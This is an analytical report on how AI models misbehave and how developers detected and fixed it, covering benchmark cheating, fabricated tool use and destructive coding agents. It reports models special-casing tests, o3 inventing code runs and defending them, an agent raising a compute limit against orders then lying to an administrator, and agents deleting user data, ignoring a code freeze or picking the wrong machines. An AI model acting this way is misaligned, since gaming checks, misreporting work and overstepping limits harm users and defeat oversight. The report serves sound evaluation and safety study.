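The cheating made it almost impossible to say how capable the model was. METR summarises capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR scored the runs with cheating as failures and more than 270 hours when it scored them as successes. Another way of scoring them gave 71 hours. METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of the model's abilities. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, so leaderboards that don't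 check how a model got its score could be misleading.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited one such leaderboard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, and Jain published Cursor's audit of the model, *Reward Hacking Is Swamping Model Intelligence Gains*, 28 days later. An auditing model read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, and judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. That figure depends on the auditing model's accuracy. Looking up an answer differs from special-casing because the retrieved code may work well for the user, even though the benchmark score is misleading.

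### Whether stronger models cheat more

These studies disagree about the effect of capability:

| Study | What tempted the agent | Did stronger models cheat more? |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Tests that no honest program can pass | Yes, except Claude models |
| Cursor's audit | Known solutions that the agent could retrieve | Generally yes, except GPT models |
| SpecBench | Long coding projects | No, they cheated less overall |
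| Thaman | Tasks with tools, in standard and harder variants | Mixed; behaviour differed by model and difficulty |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Eight settings with known exploits | Yes, within pairs where one model had further training |

A simple calculation shows how the choice of tasks could produce opposite answers. Break the cheating rate into three factors:

cheating rate = *f* × *w* × *k*

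Here *f* is the share of tasks on which the model's honest attempts fail, *w* is how often it then tries to cheat, and *k* is how often it finds a cheat that works. In this invented example, a stronger and a weaker model are equally willing to cheat. The stronger one fails less often but is better at finding cheats that work.

| | *f* | *w* | *k* | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, ordinary tasks | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
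| Stronger model, ordinary tasks | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Weaker model, impossible tasks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Stronger model, impossible tasks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% |

The stronger model cheats less on ordinary tasks because it can usually solve them honestly. On impossible tasks every honest attempt fails, and the stronger model cheats more because it is better at finding exploits. This would explain why stronger models cheat more in ImpossibleBench but less in SpecBench, if they could finish more of the SpecBench projects honestly. It also fits Thaman's finding that hacking can return on harder variants, and Anthropic's figures, in which Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped cheating on problems it could solve but still cheated on about half of the impossible ones.

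The calculation leaves out agents that cheat before they are stuck. An agent that can download a repair in seconds may do so without trying the problem, and Cursor's audit would count that. In such cases *f* hardly matters, and the rate depends mostly on whether the agent has access to a repair and how likely it is to look for one.

Differences between tasks can't explain the exceptions for Claude in ImpossibleBench and for GPT models in Cursor's audit, though, because every model in a benchmark faces the same tasks. These exceptions must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training. A developer that repairs its environments lowers *w*, and its newer models can then cheat less even as they become more capable. Training can also increase cheating, since Thaman associates reinforcement learning with more hacking. A comparison across developers therefore mixes capability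 with how much reinforcement learning each model had and how well its developer guarded against cheating during that training.

Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 make a slightly better comparison, because Anthropic released them on the same day with the same countermeasures. Opus 4 was generally more capable, and in Anthropic's corrected table it cheated more than Sonnet 4 on four of the six measures and equally on the other two. The models probably differed in more than capability, and several of the gaps are small. But the comparison suggests that greater capability doesn't make a model less likely to cheat on tasks chosen to tempt it.

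A good result for a developer's models in one study also doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. Cursor's audit found that GPT models did not follow the general trend, but in the same week METR reported record cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The newest releases

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic followed Claude Opus 5.5 with the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Announcements*.

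Anthropic said the model underlying Fable 5.2 performed as well as or better than recent versions on most alignment measures, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. The claim doesn't include a rate for special-casing, and it allows for some measures having worsened. The cheating rates for Opus 4.7 are also a poor guide to Fable 5.2, because consecutive Opus models responded so differently to the anti-hacking prompt.

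Under the dating rules, the first shipped fix is the release of the Claude 4 models, which helped only users who switched to them. An independent check came no later than October 23, 2025, the date of ImpossibleBench.

*Claude 3.7 Sonnet, test special-casing, fix. R and P February 24, 2025; F May 22, 2025 (model fix, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4); V October 23, 2025 at the latest (ImpossibleBench). Remediation 87 days; verification at most 154; exposure 87, or up to 212 if counted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), both provisional. Later releases: lower rates on Anthropic's tests, but Opus 4.7 still at 45% on impossible tasks without the anti-hacking prompt.*

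## Fabricated tool use: first records, fixes and later releases

A false claim to have run a program leaves no evidence in the answer, unlike test special-casing, which a programmer can find in the code, so catching it requires checking what the model actually did. Transluce, an outside auditor, appears to have published the first clear record of such claims by a reasoning model on April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. OpenAI shipped a model fix with GPT-5, 113 days later. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 deceived users less than half as often as o3, but the rate of lying about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

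### Transluce's test of o3

Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and gave it no tool for running code, so any claim to have run a program had to be false. Transluce's staff wrote some of the prompts and had AI agents write others, which produced more than 1,000 conversations. In 71 of them, or about 7% at most, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because the testers were looking for false claims, and the 71 leave out any that didn't mention a laptop.

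When a tester challenged these claims, o3 often made up more details to defend them. In one conversation, the tester asked for a random 512-bit prime number (about 155 digits), and o3 gave a number that it claimed to have checked with a program. When the tester pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 blamed a copying error, then claimed that it no longer had the original. A real primality test would have rejected a multiple of 3 at once. Asking a model whether it ran something is therefore a bad way to find out, because the user may get a more detailed false account.

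Fabricated tool use was harder to spot in ChatGPT than in Transluce's test. OpenAI released o3 with tools for browsing the web and running Python, so a claim to have run code could well be true. Users had to look at the record of tool calls to see whether it was.

### OpenAI's account of o3 on the same day

OpenAI's system card for o3 reported a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 and 16% for o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right as well as more wrong. Accuracy was 59% for o3, up from 47% for o1. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. A model that rarely declines to answer is probably also more likely to invent a check it couldn't perform, though PersonQA doesn't test for that.

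The other problem was deception, which the outside evaluator Apollo Research had tested for. In one scenario, Apollo gave an agent 100 credits of computing time, too few for its task, and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator later asked about this, it claimed to have stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success. In a second scenario, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. OpenAI advised everyday users to be aware of such differences between what the models say and what they do.

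Transluce's report is a better candidate for the first public record of fabricated tool use in o3 than Apollo's findings, though those come close to a warning about it. In Transluce's conversations, o3 claimed to have done things it hadn't. In Apollo's scenarios, it concealed things it had done or broke its word about them, after Apollo had given it a goal and strongly nudged it to pursue that goal. A programmer who read Apollo's findings would learn that o3 might hide a forbidden step, but not that it might invent a test run.

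Users soon complained about o3. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, thezvi quoted some of them, including Peter Wildeford, who wrote after a few days of use that the model tried "to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". He was describing false content rather than false claims about using tools, and he may not have been able to see whether o3 had also invented the work behind that content.

Transluce tested o3 before its release, but the date when OpenAI first recognised the failure isn't public. OpenAI had acknowledged it by August 7, 2025, when it wrote in the GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or fabricated prior experiences.

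### Invented references in 2024

A possible earlier record is OpenAI's card for o1-preview and o1-mini, published on September 12, 2024. For that card, OpenAI had GPT-4o read o1-preview's chain of thought and final answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts, looking for cases where the model knowingly misled the user. The results were:

| What the monitor flagged | Share of all 102,443 responses | Number |
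|---|---|---|
| False answers that the model seemed to know were false | 0.38% | 389 |
| False answers given by mistake | 0.18% | 183 |
| Answers more confident than the reasoning behind them | 0.02% | 18 |
| Answers flagged for other, fairly harmless reasons | 0.22% | 221 |
| All flagged answers | 0.79% | 811 |

The first row covers only answers where the chain of thought contained some evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong. This mostly happened when users asked for articles, websites or books that the model had no way to search for. In the published example, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. In its chain of thought, the model noted that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses, "so should format plausible ones". It then offered a recipe with a link and a description, followed by eleven more references that didn't exist.

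The example resembles o3's imaginary laptop. The model lacked a tool, acknowledged this in its reasoning, and hid it from the user in its answer. But o1-preview didn't claim to have searched for the recipes. A link with a summary arguably implies that someone opened the page, though a model can also recall a real link from its training data. If fabricated tool use must include a claim about an action, the 2024 card describes a closely related behavior and isn't the first record.

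The card shows that OpenAI had a monitor for finding such failures seven months before o3. OpenAI called it rudimentary. It was 92% accurate on a small internal set of examples, and the company used artificial prompts instead of real conversations. Even so, a monitor that can detect a model inventing links because it can't browse might also detect a model inventing a test run because it can't execute code.

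### Counting from o3, o1 or o1-preview

Transluce found the same false claims in o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI had released on December 5, 2024 and January 31, 2025. The detection lag then depends on which model starts the count and what counts as the failure:

| What counts as the failure | Start of the count | First public record | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools, in o3 only | o3, April 16, 2025 | Transluce, April 16, 2025 | 0 days |
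| False claims about tools, in any reasoning model known to make them | o1, December 5, 2024 | Transluce, April 16, 2025 | 132 days |
| The same, if o1-preview also made them | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | Transluce, April 16, 2025 | 216 days |
| Invented references as well | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | OpenAI, September 12, 2024 | 0 days |

The second row counts from the first model known to show the failure. The third row counts from o1-preview, the first model in the line, and its 216 days are an upper limit because the evidence against o1-preview concerns references, not fabricated tool use. If o1-preview's invented links count as the same failure, the start moves back to September 2024, but the first public record must move back too, because OpenAI's card disclosed the links on the first day.

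An outside report on o3-mini could also shorten the lag. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They found that models sometimes claim to have completed tasks beyond their abilities, and that a reasoning model's chain of thought often shows the deception is intentional. Pretending to have worked through an algorithm is very close to pretending to have run it. Their post can't be older than o3-mini, so if it came out before Transluce's report, it would make the first record at most 75 days earlier.

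### Possible causes

OpenAI hides o3's full chain of thought from outsiders, so Transluce could only offer hypotheses about why the model behaved this way. One was that training rewards correct answers and gives no credit for admitting that a task is impossible, so a model does better by guessing confidently. Another was that o3 had learned to rely on code tools during training and kept answering as though it had them when it didn't. The software around the model also removes the reasoning behind earlier answers from the conversation. Transluce's third hypothesis was that when a user asks how o3 arrived at a number, o3 no longer has that reasoning and may invent a plausible explanation.

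The missing reasoning could explain why o3 kept defending a false claim, but not why it made the claim in its first answer, when its reasoning was still available. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the old reasoning in the conversation and counting how often the model still defends a false claim. Testing the hypothesis about tools would require comparing models trained with and without them.

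Halstead and Westover suggest deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its written safety policies, as another possible cause of o3-mini's behaviour. They argue that the behaviour might follow predictably from this training, but they also propose alternative explanations and experiments to distinguish between them. If the chain of thought shows a model planning the deception, the loss of its working can't fully explain the behaviour.

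OpenAI's later explanation is closest to Transluce's first hypothesis. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that a model may learn some deception from deceptive text early in training and more during reinforcement learning, where it earns a high reward if it tricks a fallible grader. OpenAI can see its own training runs, so its view deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but the company didn't measure how much each cause contributed.

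### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It had put the reasoning version of the model into tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting this. OpenAI chose three settings in which earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive:

- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large for it.
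- Questions that required a tool such as a web browser, when OpenAI had disabled the tool or made it return errors.
- Requests with something important missing, such as a question about an image that the user hadn't attached.

Deliberately breaking the browser in a training task can change the incentive to make up answers. Suppose a grader accepts a made-up answer 30% of the time, and an accepted answer earns a reward of 1. If the browser breaks by accident, making something up earns 0.3 on average and admitting the failure earns 0, so training favours making things up. But if the developer broke the browser on purpose, it knows that admitting failure is the right response and can give that a reward of 1. Made-up answers would then earn as much only if the grader accepted every one.

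A model could overgeneralize from honesty training and give up on tasks it could have finished. OpenAI's deception results don't include a rate for this. OpenAI later began tracking a somewhat similar behavior in GPT-5.1, which asked for needless confirmation instead of continuing the task, but it isn't clear whether the honesty training contributed.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 on four tests. The relative reduction is the fall in the rate divided by o3's rate. For coding, it is (0.47 − 0.17) ÷ 0.47, or 64%.

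| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in impossible coding tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 | 64% |
| Deception when browsing tools are broken | 0.61 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Deception about missing images | 0.87 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Failure to abstain on unanswerable questions | 0.56 | 0.47 | 16% |

The last row comes from AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer. OpenAI reported the share of questions each model correctly declined, 0.44 for o3 and 0.53 for GPT-5. The table subtracts these shares from 1 so that lower is better in every row.

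The three large reductions are in settings that closely resemble the training, as we would expect if GPT-5 had partly learned to recognise those settings. AbstentionBench is the only one of the four tests that someone else had designed for this purpose, and GPT-5's improvement on it was modest. It also measures something different, since a model can answer an unanswerable question without claiming to have used a tool. The broken-browser test is the most relevant to fabricated tool use, and GPT-5 was still deceptive in about one in nine responses after the fix.

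In the coding tests, GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 with 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle that OpenAI tried. OpenAI used the latest version of o3 as the baseline rather than the April release, and warned that o3's figures might differ slightly from those at launch.

### Deception in real conversations

Models can often tell that they are in a test, so OpenAI also used a monitor to check the chain of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5. This 56% relative reduction is smaller than the reductions on the three tests that resembled the training. The monitor covered many kinds of deception, some minor, so the 2.1% isn't a rate of false claims about tools.

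On an internal set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases (its recall). These figures can't simply be used to correct the 4.8% and 2.1%, because precision depends on how common deception is in the set. If half of the examples had been deceptive, the monitor would have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. In real use it flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5 responses, so the examples must have been mostly honest, or the honest ones must have been unusually hard to classify.

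False alarms would probably make the improvement look smaller than it was. If they accounted for one percentage point of each model's measured rate, the real rate would have fallen from 3.8% to 1.1%, a reduction of 71%.

A more serious worry is that GPT-5 might have been just as deceptive but reasoned about it less openly, as happened when OpenAI penalised a model's reasoning in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. OpenAI addressed this indirectly in April 2026 by adding a section to the GPT-5 card on how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. GPT-5 was easier to monitor than o3 on average, which makes hidden deception a less likely explanation for the fall, though the tests weren't specifically about false claims of tool use.

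GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, in which it sometimes did not cite sources although its standing instructions required them. OpenAI noted that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite.

In its own tests, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 took deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, compared with about 8% for o3. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and deceived less often when it did, so the lower rate could partly reflect better recognition of tests. Apollo's scenarios cover scheming and other strategic deception, so its result supports OpenAI's general claim but doesn't confirm the fix for fabricated tool use. The result, which appeared in OpenAI's card, is also not a substitute for an auditor repeating Transluce's test after the release.

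### GPT-5.1 and the calculator

GPT-5.1, released on November 12, 2025, had a new form of the problem. It used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. For example, if a user asked for a country's population density, the model might recall the population and area from its training, divide them in the browser tool, and present the result as though it had looked it up.

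OpenAI attributed the habit to a fault in training that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If the reward checks only that the model called the tool, a useless call can satisfy it, and a sum is about the easiest call to make. This makes the case a mixture of reward hacking and fabricated tool use. Checking the log for a tool call would miss the problem because the model did make one, so someone has to read what the model typed into the tool.

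OpenAI's descriptions of the habit differ slightly. Williams and colleagues define it by what the model does, while the GPT-5.4 card calls it "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which also suggests a motive. The habit is plausibly connected to GPT-5's reluctance to cite sources, since a calculation doesn't need a citation, but OpenAI doesn't make that connection.

OpenAI seems to have found GPT-5.1's calculator habit only after the release, since Williams and colleagues ran their search of simulated conversations in retrospect. They date OpenAI's earlier research on such behaviour to December 2025, and OpenAI says its earlier research reported the habit. The first public record therefore probably dates from December 1–31, 19 to 49 days after the release. Someone working on the training could have noticed the faulty reward sooner, but no public date shows that they did.

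### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of real use, significantly less often than GPT-5.1 and slightly less often than GPT-5. Monitors found this by reading the chain of thought in traffic from trials before the full release. The figure covers lying about which tools the model ran or what they returned, as well as invented facts, overconfidence, reward hacking and claims to be working in the background.

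However, GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to make up an answer when images were missing, one of the settings OpenAI had targeted in GPT-5's training. OpenAI traced this partly to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.2 prioritized following such rules, which left it unable to explain that it had no image.

That explains how the failure happens, but the failure is still harmful. If a company's software sends thousands of charts to the model and stores the integers it gets back, an invented number looks exactly like a real reading. The strict prompts also can't fully explain the failure unless they were new. OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on a version of the same benchmark, also with its images removed, and it was deceptive in only 9% of responses. If the prompts hadn't changed, GPT-5.2 had become more inclined to follow the required format even when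 that meant being dishonest.

GPT-5.2 also regressed on coding tasks that didn't match the code it was given. It tended to build the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI called this unintended but arguably benign, because the model had made an honest attempt. That seems right under a strict definition of fabricated tool use, provided the agent tells the user what it has built.

More detailed figures exist for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on March 5, 2026. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 grade samples of real ChatGPT conversations with both models, giving it access to the chain of thought. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

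| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 ÷ GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 35.2 | 3.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 322.3 | 1.2 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 259.1 | 1.0 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 | 0.5 |

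"Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing tool results, which is close to what Transluce found in o3. It rose about threefold, from about one reply in 1,500 to one in 480. The calculator habit also rose about threefold, from a much lower rate. The smallest count behind these figures is roughly 22 cases in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, for the calculator habit in GPT-5.2. Even with a count that small, chance is very unlikely to produce a threefold difference.

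The increases don't prove that GPT-5.4 was three times as prone to lie, because it may also have used tools more often. That would raise the rate per reply even if the rate per tool call stayed the same. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied as much over the life of one model as between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' standing instructions. But a threefold change is larger than most of that variation, and a stricter grader is an unlikely explanation because the other rows of the table show no general rise.

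OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.4 card that, based on its pre-release estimates, very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. It is debatable whether a threefold rise to 0.2% of replies counts as "very significant". The simulation's forecasts, published after the release, were nearly right for lying about tools but far too low for the calculator habit.

OpenAI had changed its method by the time of GPT-5.6, so rates from the newer cards are hard to add to this series, and the table alone doesn't show whether the rise has continued.

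### Other developers

The evidence about Anthropic's models is less direct. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented an article summary and citations, it didn't claim to have used a particular tool.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a case closer to o3's, in emails that Claude agents wrote to people outside their project. Claude Opus 4.1 confused a rejection it had received with a claim of "social proof" by another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over dozens of emails, this grew into a claim that Heifer International, a charity, had validated the agents' tool and was deploying it around the world. AI Digest found no stated intention to lie in the agents' chains of thought. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim.

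This false claim is about a result rather than about running a tool, but it shows a weakness in OpenAI's figures. A monitor that checks whether the model admits to misleading someone could find nothing in those chains of thought, although comparing the emails with the notes reveals the false claim immediately. OpenAI's rates could therefore miss false statements that a model makes without reasoning about them.

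There is no established, dated case for Google's Gemini models comparable with Transluce's report. This is not evidence that Gemini models invent tool use less often, because the OpenAI cases came to light through an auditor with early access and a developer that published rates from its own traffic. A fair comparison would require giving every developer's models the same tasks and broken tools, then checking each claim against the log.

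*OpenAI o1-preview, invented references. R, P and A September 12, 2024 (OpenAI's system card); K before release, date unknown; F and V not established. Detection: public 0 days, developer before release. Disclosure unknown.*

*OpenAI o3, fabricated tool use. R April 16, 2025; K unknown; P April 16, 2025 (Transluce); A August 7, 2025 at the latest; F August 7, 2025 (model fix, GPT-5); V not established. Detection: public 0 days, or 132 if counted from o1 and at most 216 from o1-preview. Disclosure unknown; remediation 113; exposure 113, or 245 if counted from o1, both provisional. Later releases: lower deception overall in GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.*

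*OpenAI GPT-5.1, browser used as a calculator. R November 12, 2025; K December 2025 at the latest; P and A December 2025 (OpenAI); F and V not established. Detection at most 49 days; disclosure unknown; exposure at least 120 days, since the habit was still present in GPT-5.4's traffic of March 12 to 26, 2026. Later releases: 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and 35 in GPT-5.4.*

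## Destructive actions on users' data: incidents, product fixes and model fixes

People tend to notice destructive actions sooner than fabricated tool use. When Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, the customer complained publicly within about a day, and Replit began releasing a product fix within two days of the complaint. Fixing the models has taken longer. OpenAI first published a test for accidental destruction in November 2025, and its GPT-5.6 models of July 2026 still failed to protect users' work in 17% to 27% of that test.

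### The Replit deletion, day by day

Replit's customers describe the software they want, and an AI agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, spent about 100 hours building a business application this way and posted about it on X. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* and two other press accounts give most of the dates:

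- **July 13, 2025.** On Day 4 of the project, Lemkin starts posting daily details. He finds the work "addictive" but reports some frustrations.
- **July 17.** On Day 8, he writes that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". It had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test (a small automatic check of one piece of code).
- **July 17 or 18.** The agent deletes the production database, the one holding the application's live data, during a code freeze in which it was supposed to change nothing. It then tells Lemkin that he can't restore an earlier version.
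- **July 18.** Lemkin posts that Replit's agent has deleted the entire database.
- **July 20.** Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledges the deletion and announces changes.

The exact day of the deletion is uncertain. The technology news site The Stack reproduces Lemkin's post with the date July 18, but his firm is in California, then seven hours behind universal time, so the post could date from the evening of July 17 there.

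According to Fortune, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, although the agent had said a rollback wouldn't work. Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also undid database changes. The agent's false statement was itself dangerous because a user who believes it may stop looking for a backup.

Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which may explain why it was wrong about rollback. If so, the agent made a factual error, though it should have reported that it lacked the information. The false statements about the unit test are closer to fabricated tool use, but confirming that would require a log of the agent's tool calls.

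When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked at empty query results, run commands without permission and "destroyed months of work in seconds", though the project was only in its second week. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, as o3's invented explanations showed. Masad gave better evidence of the deletion when he confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database.

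The Stack was sceptical of Lemkin, pointing out that he hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" overstated the status of such a new project, and that he had believed what the agent told him about rollback without checking the guide. Reading the guide would have ended his alarm sooner, but none of these points explains why an agent doing development work could write to live data. Masad didn't blame the user, and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible".

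### What Replit shipped and what it promised

Masad's reply mixed finished work with plans, and press reports sometimes ran them together. His statements put the measures at different stages:

| Measure | Status around July 20, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Backups and a one-click restore | Already available |
| Separate development and production databases | Rollout started that weekend |
| Access to internal documentation for the agent | Fix rolling out |
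| Staging environments (rehearsal copies of the live system) | "In the works" |
| Planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss code but not change it | In development |

Fortune also lists improvements to the rollback system, without a separate date.

The database split counts as *F*, the first shipped fix. July 20 was a Sunday, so the rollout began on July 19 or 20, one or two days after Lemkin's post. The date it reached every customer is unknown. Masad promised the staging environments and the planning-only mode without giving delivery dates, so both should stay open in the record until a dated release note shows that customers had them.

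Splitting the databases should keep an agent from reaching live data, but the agent could still ignore a code freeze and rewrite the code. Lemkin's freeze appears to have been only an instruction to the agent. A planning-only mode would enforce a freeze by removing the agent's ability to make changes, without relying on the model to follow instructions. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, similarly told TechTarget that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone.

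Replit may have known about part of the problem earlier. The Stack reports that users, including Lemkin, complained that the agent ignored code freezes, but it doesn't date the other users' complaints. Earlier deletions by other companies' agents may also have been reported only in bug trackers, for example by a programmer who lost a folder in 2024 and restored it from a backup. July 18 is therefore the date of the first public record of this incident, but the first public record of any destructive action by an agent may be earlier.

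Lemkin recovered the data, so the OECD's register is also wrong to refer to "permanent data loss" in its AI-generated explanation of why the Replit case counts as an incident.

### The GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026

A year later, several developers lost data to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes three reports. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, said Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Joey Kudish said it had deleted files it should not have touched. The OECD's register entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), is dated July 12, so the first of these deletions had happened by then.

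OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of cases of file deletion, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. They occurred when users had turned on Full Access Mode and the agent was running without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. The model tried to change $HOME, which normally holds the location of the user's home folder, to use it for a temporary directory. It then accidentally deleted the contents of the home folder.

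To run a test in a clean place, an agent might point $HOME at an empty temporary folder, then delete whatever $HOME points to when the test is over. But if the change applied only to the first command, $HOME will have gone back to its normal value, and the agent will delete the user's real files.

OpenAI called this "an honest mistake". That could explain Shumer's loss, but it doesn't fit Lemos's, in which the agent chose to run destructive tests and ran them on live data. His case looks more like the overeagerness described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026). OpenAI wrote there that its coding agents sometimes assume an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Standing instructions that stress persistence can make this worse.

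The preview edition of the card contained much the same warning, and customers could read it from June 26, 16 days before the date of the register entry. But the card doesn't describe the $HOME mistake.

After the complaints, OpenAI said it was adding safeguards, preparing a post-mortem and changing its developer documentation to steer users towards safer permission modes. The documentation may help new users, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do. The safeguards could count as *F* if a dated release note confirmed them.

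### How far permissions were to blame

Vaughan argues that the deletions show that the sandbox was always necessary. He writes that every reported case happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or the settings that require a user's approval. OpenAI had offered the sandbox since at least September 15, 2025, 300 days before the register entry. By default, the sandbox blocks network access and restricts file edits to the current project, which would have protected Shumer's home folder and probably any database that Lemos's agent had to reach over a network.

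But the pattern in the reports may exaggerate how much the sandbox protects users. An agent inside the sandbox can still delete files in the current project, and the loss of an afternoon's edits is less likely to make the news than the loss of a whole disk. Nobody has published the number of sessions in each mode, so the reports don't give a deletion rate for either. OpenAI said the deletions shouldn't happen even in full-access mode.

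Some tasks also require the dangerous permission. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user told Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. After the user objected, Sol stopped and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

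A confirmation that names the machines, enforced by software outside the model, is a better safeguard here than a sandbox that blocks all such deletions, because the sandbox would also have blocked the task. The user had approved deleting three machines, and comparing the names would have shown that the agent was about to delete three others.

### The first test for accidental destruction

The clearest dated record of an attempted model fix concerns OpenAI's Codex models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5-Codex on September 15, mentions the deletion of all files on a computer only as something an attacker might trick the agent into doing. It reports no test for accidental deletion.

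That changed on November 18 with OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). OpenAI wrote that requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to dangerous operations, and gave four examples:

| Command | What it does | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` | Deletes a folder and its contents without asking | Everything in the folder |
| `git clean -xfd` | Deletes files that the version-control system Git isn't tracking | New files and local settings |
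| `git reset --hard` | Returns tracked files to a saved state | Edits not yet saved in Git |
| `git push --force` | Replaces the history on a shared server | Colleagues' saved changes |

All four have ordinary uses, so an agent can't simply avoid them. It has to work out whether anything it is about to remove belongs to somebody else.

OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. Suppose an agent is repairing a payment form while the user changes a tax rate in the same project. The agent runs the tests, finds a failure it can't explain, and resets the files to an earlier version that passed. This gets the form working again but erases the user's tax change.

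To train its coding agent not to revert users' edits, OpenAI added a second model during reinforcement learning that played the user and made conflicting edits. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert them.

The size of that reward matters, though OpenAI didn't publish it. In an invented example, finishing the task earns 1 and leaving the user's edits alone earns a bonus *b*. An agent that reverts the edits always finishes and earns 1. An agent that works around them finishes with probability *p*, so on average it earns *p* + *b*. Protecting the edits pays only if

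*b* > 1 − *p*

If the agent can work around the edits 60% of the time, the bonus has to exceed 0.4. The bonus has to be larger on harder tasks, so a model trained with a fixed bonus could learn to respect users' edits on easy tasks but still override them on hard ones.

OpenAI then built a test that fills the agent's workspace with users' changes and data, chosen to complicate the task, and checks whether they survive. A score of 0.75 appears to mean that the agent avoided destroying them in 75% of cases.

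### The scores, model by model

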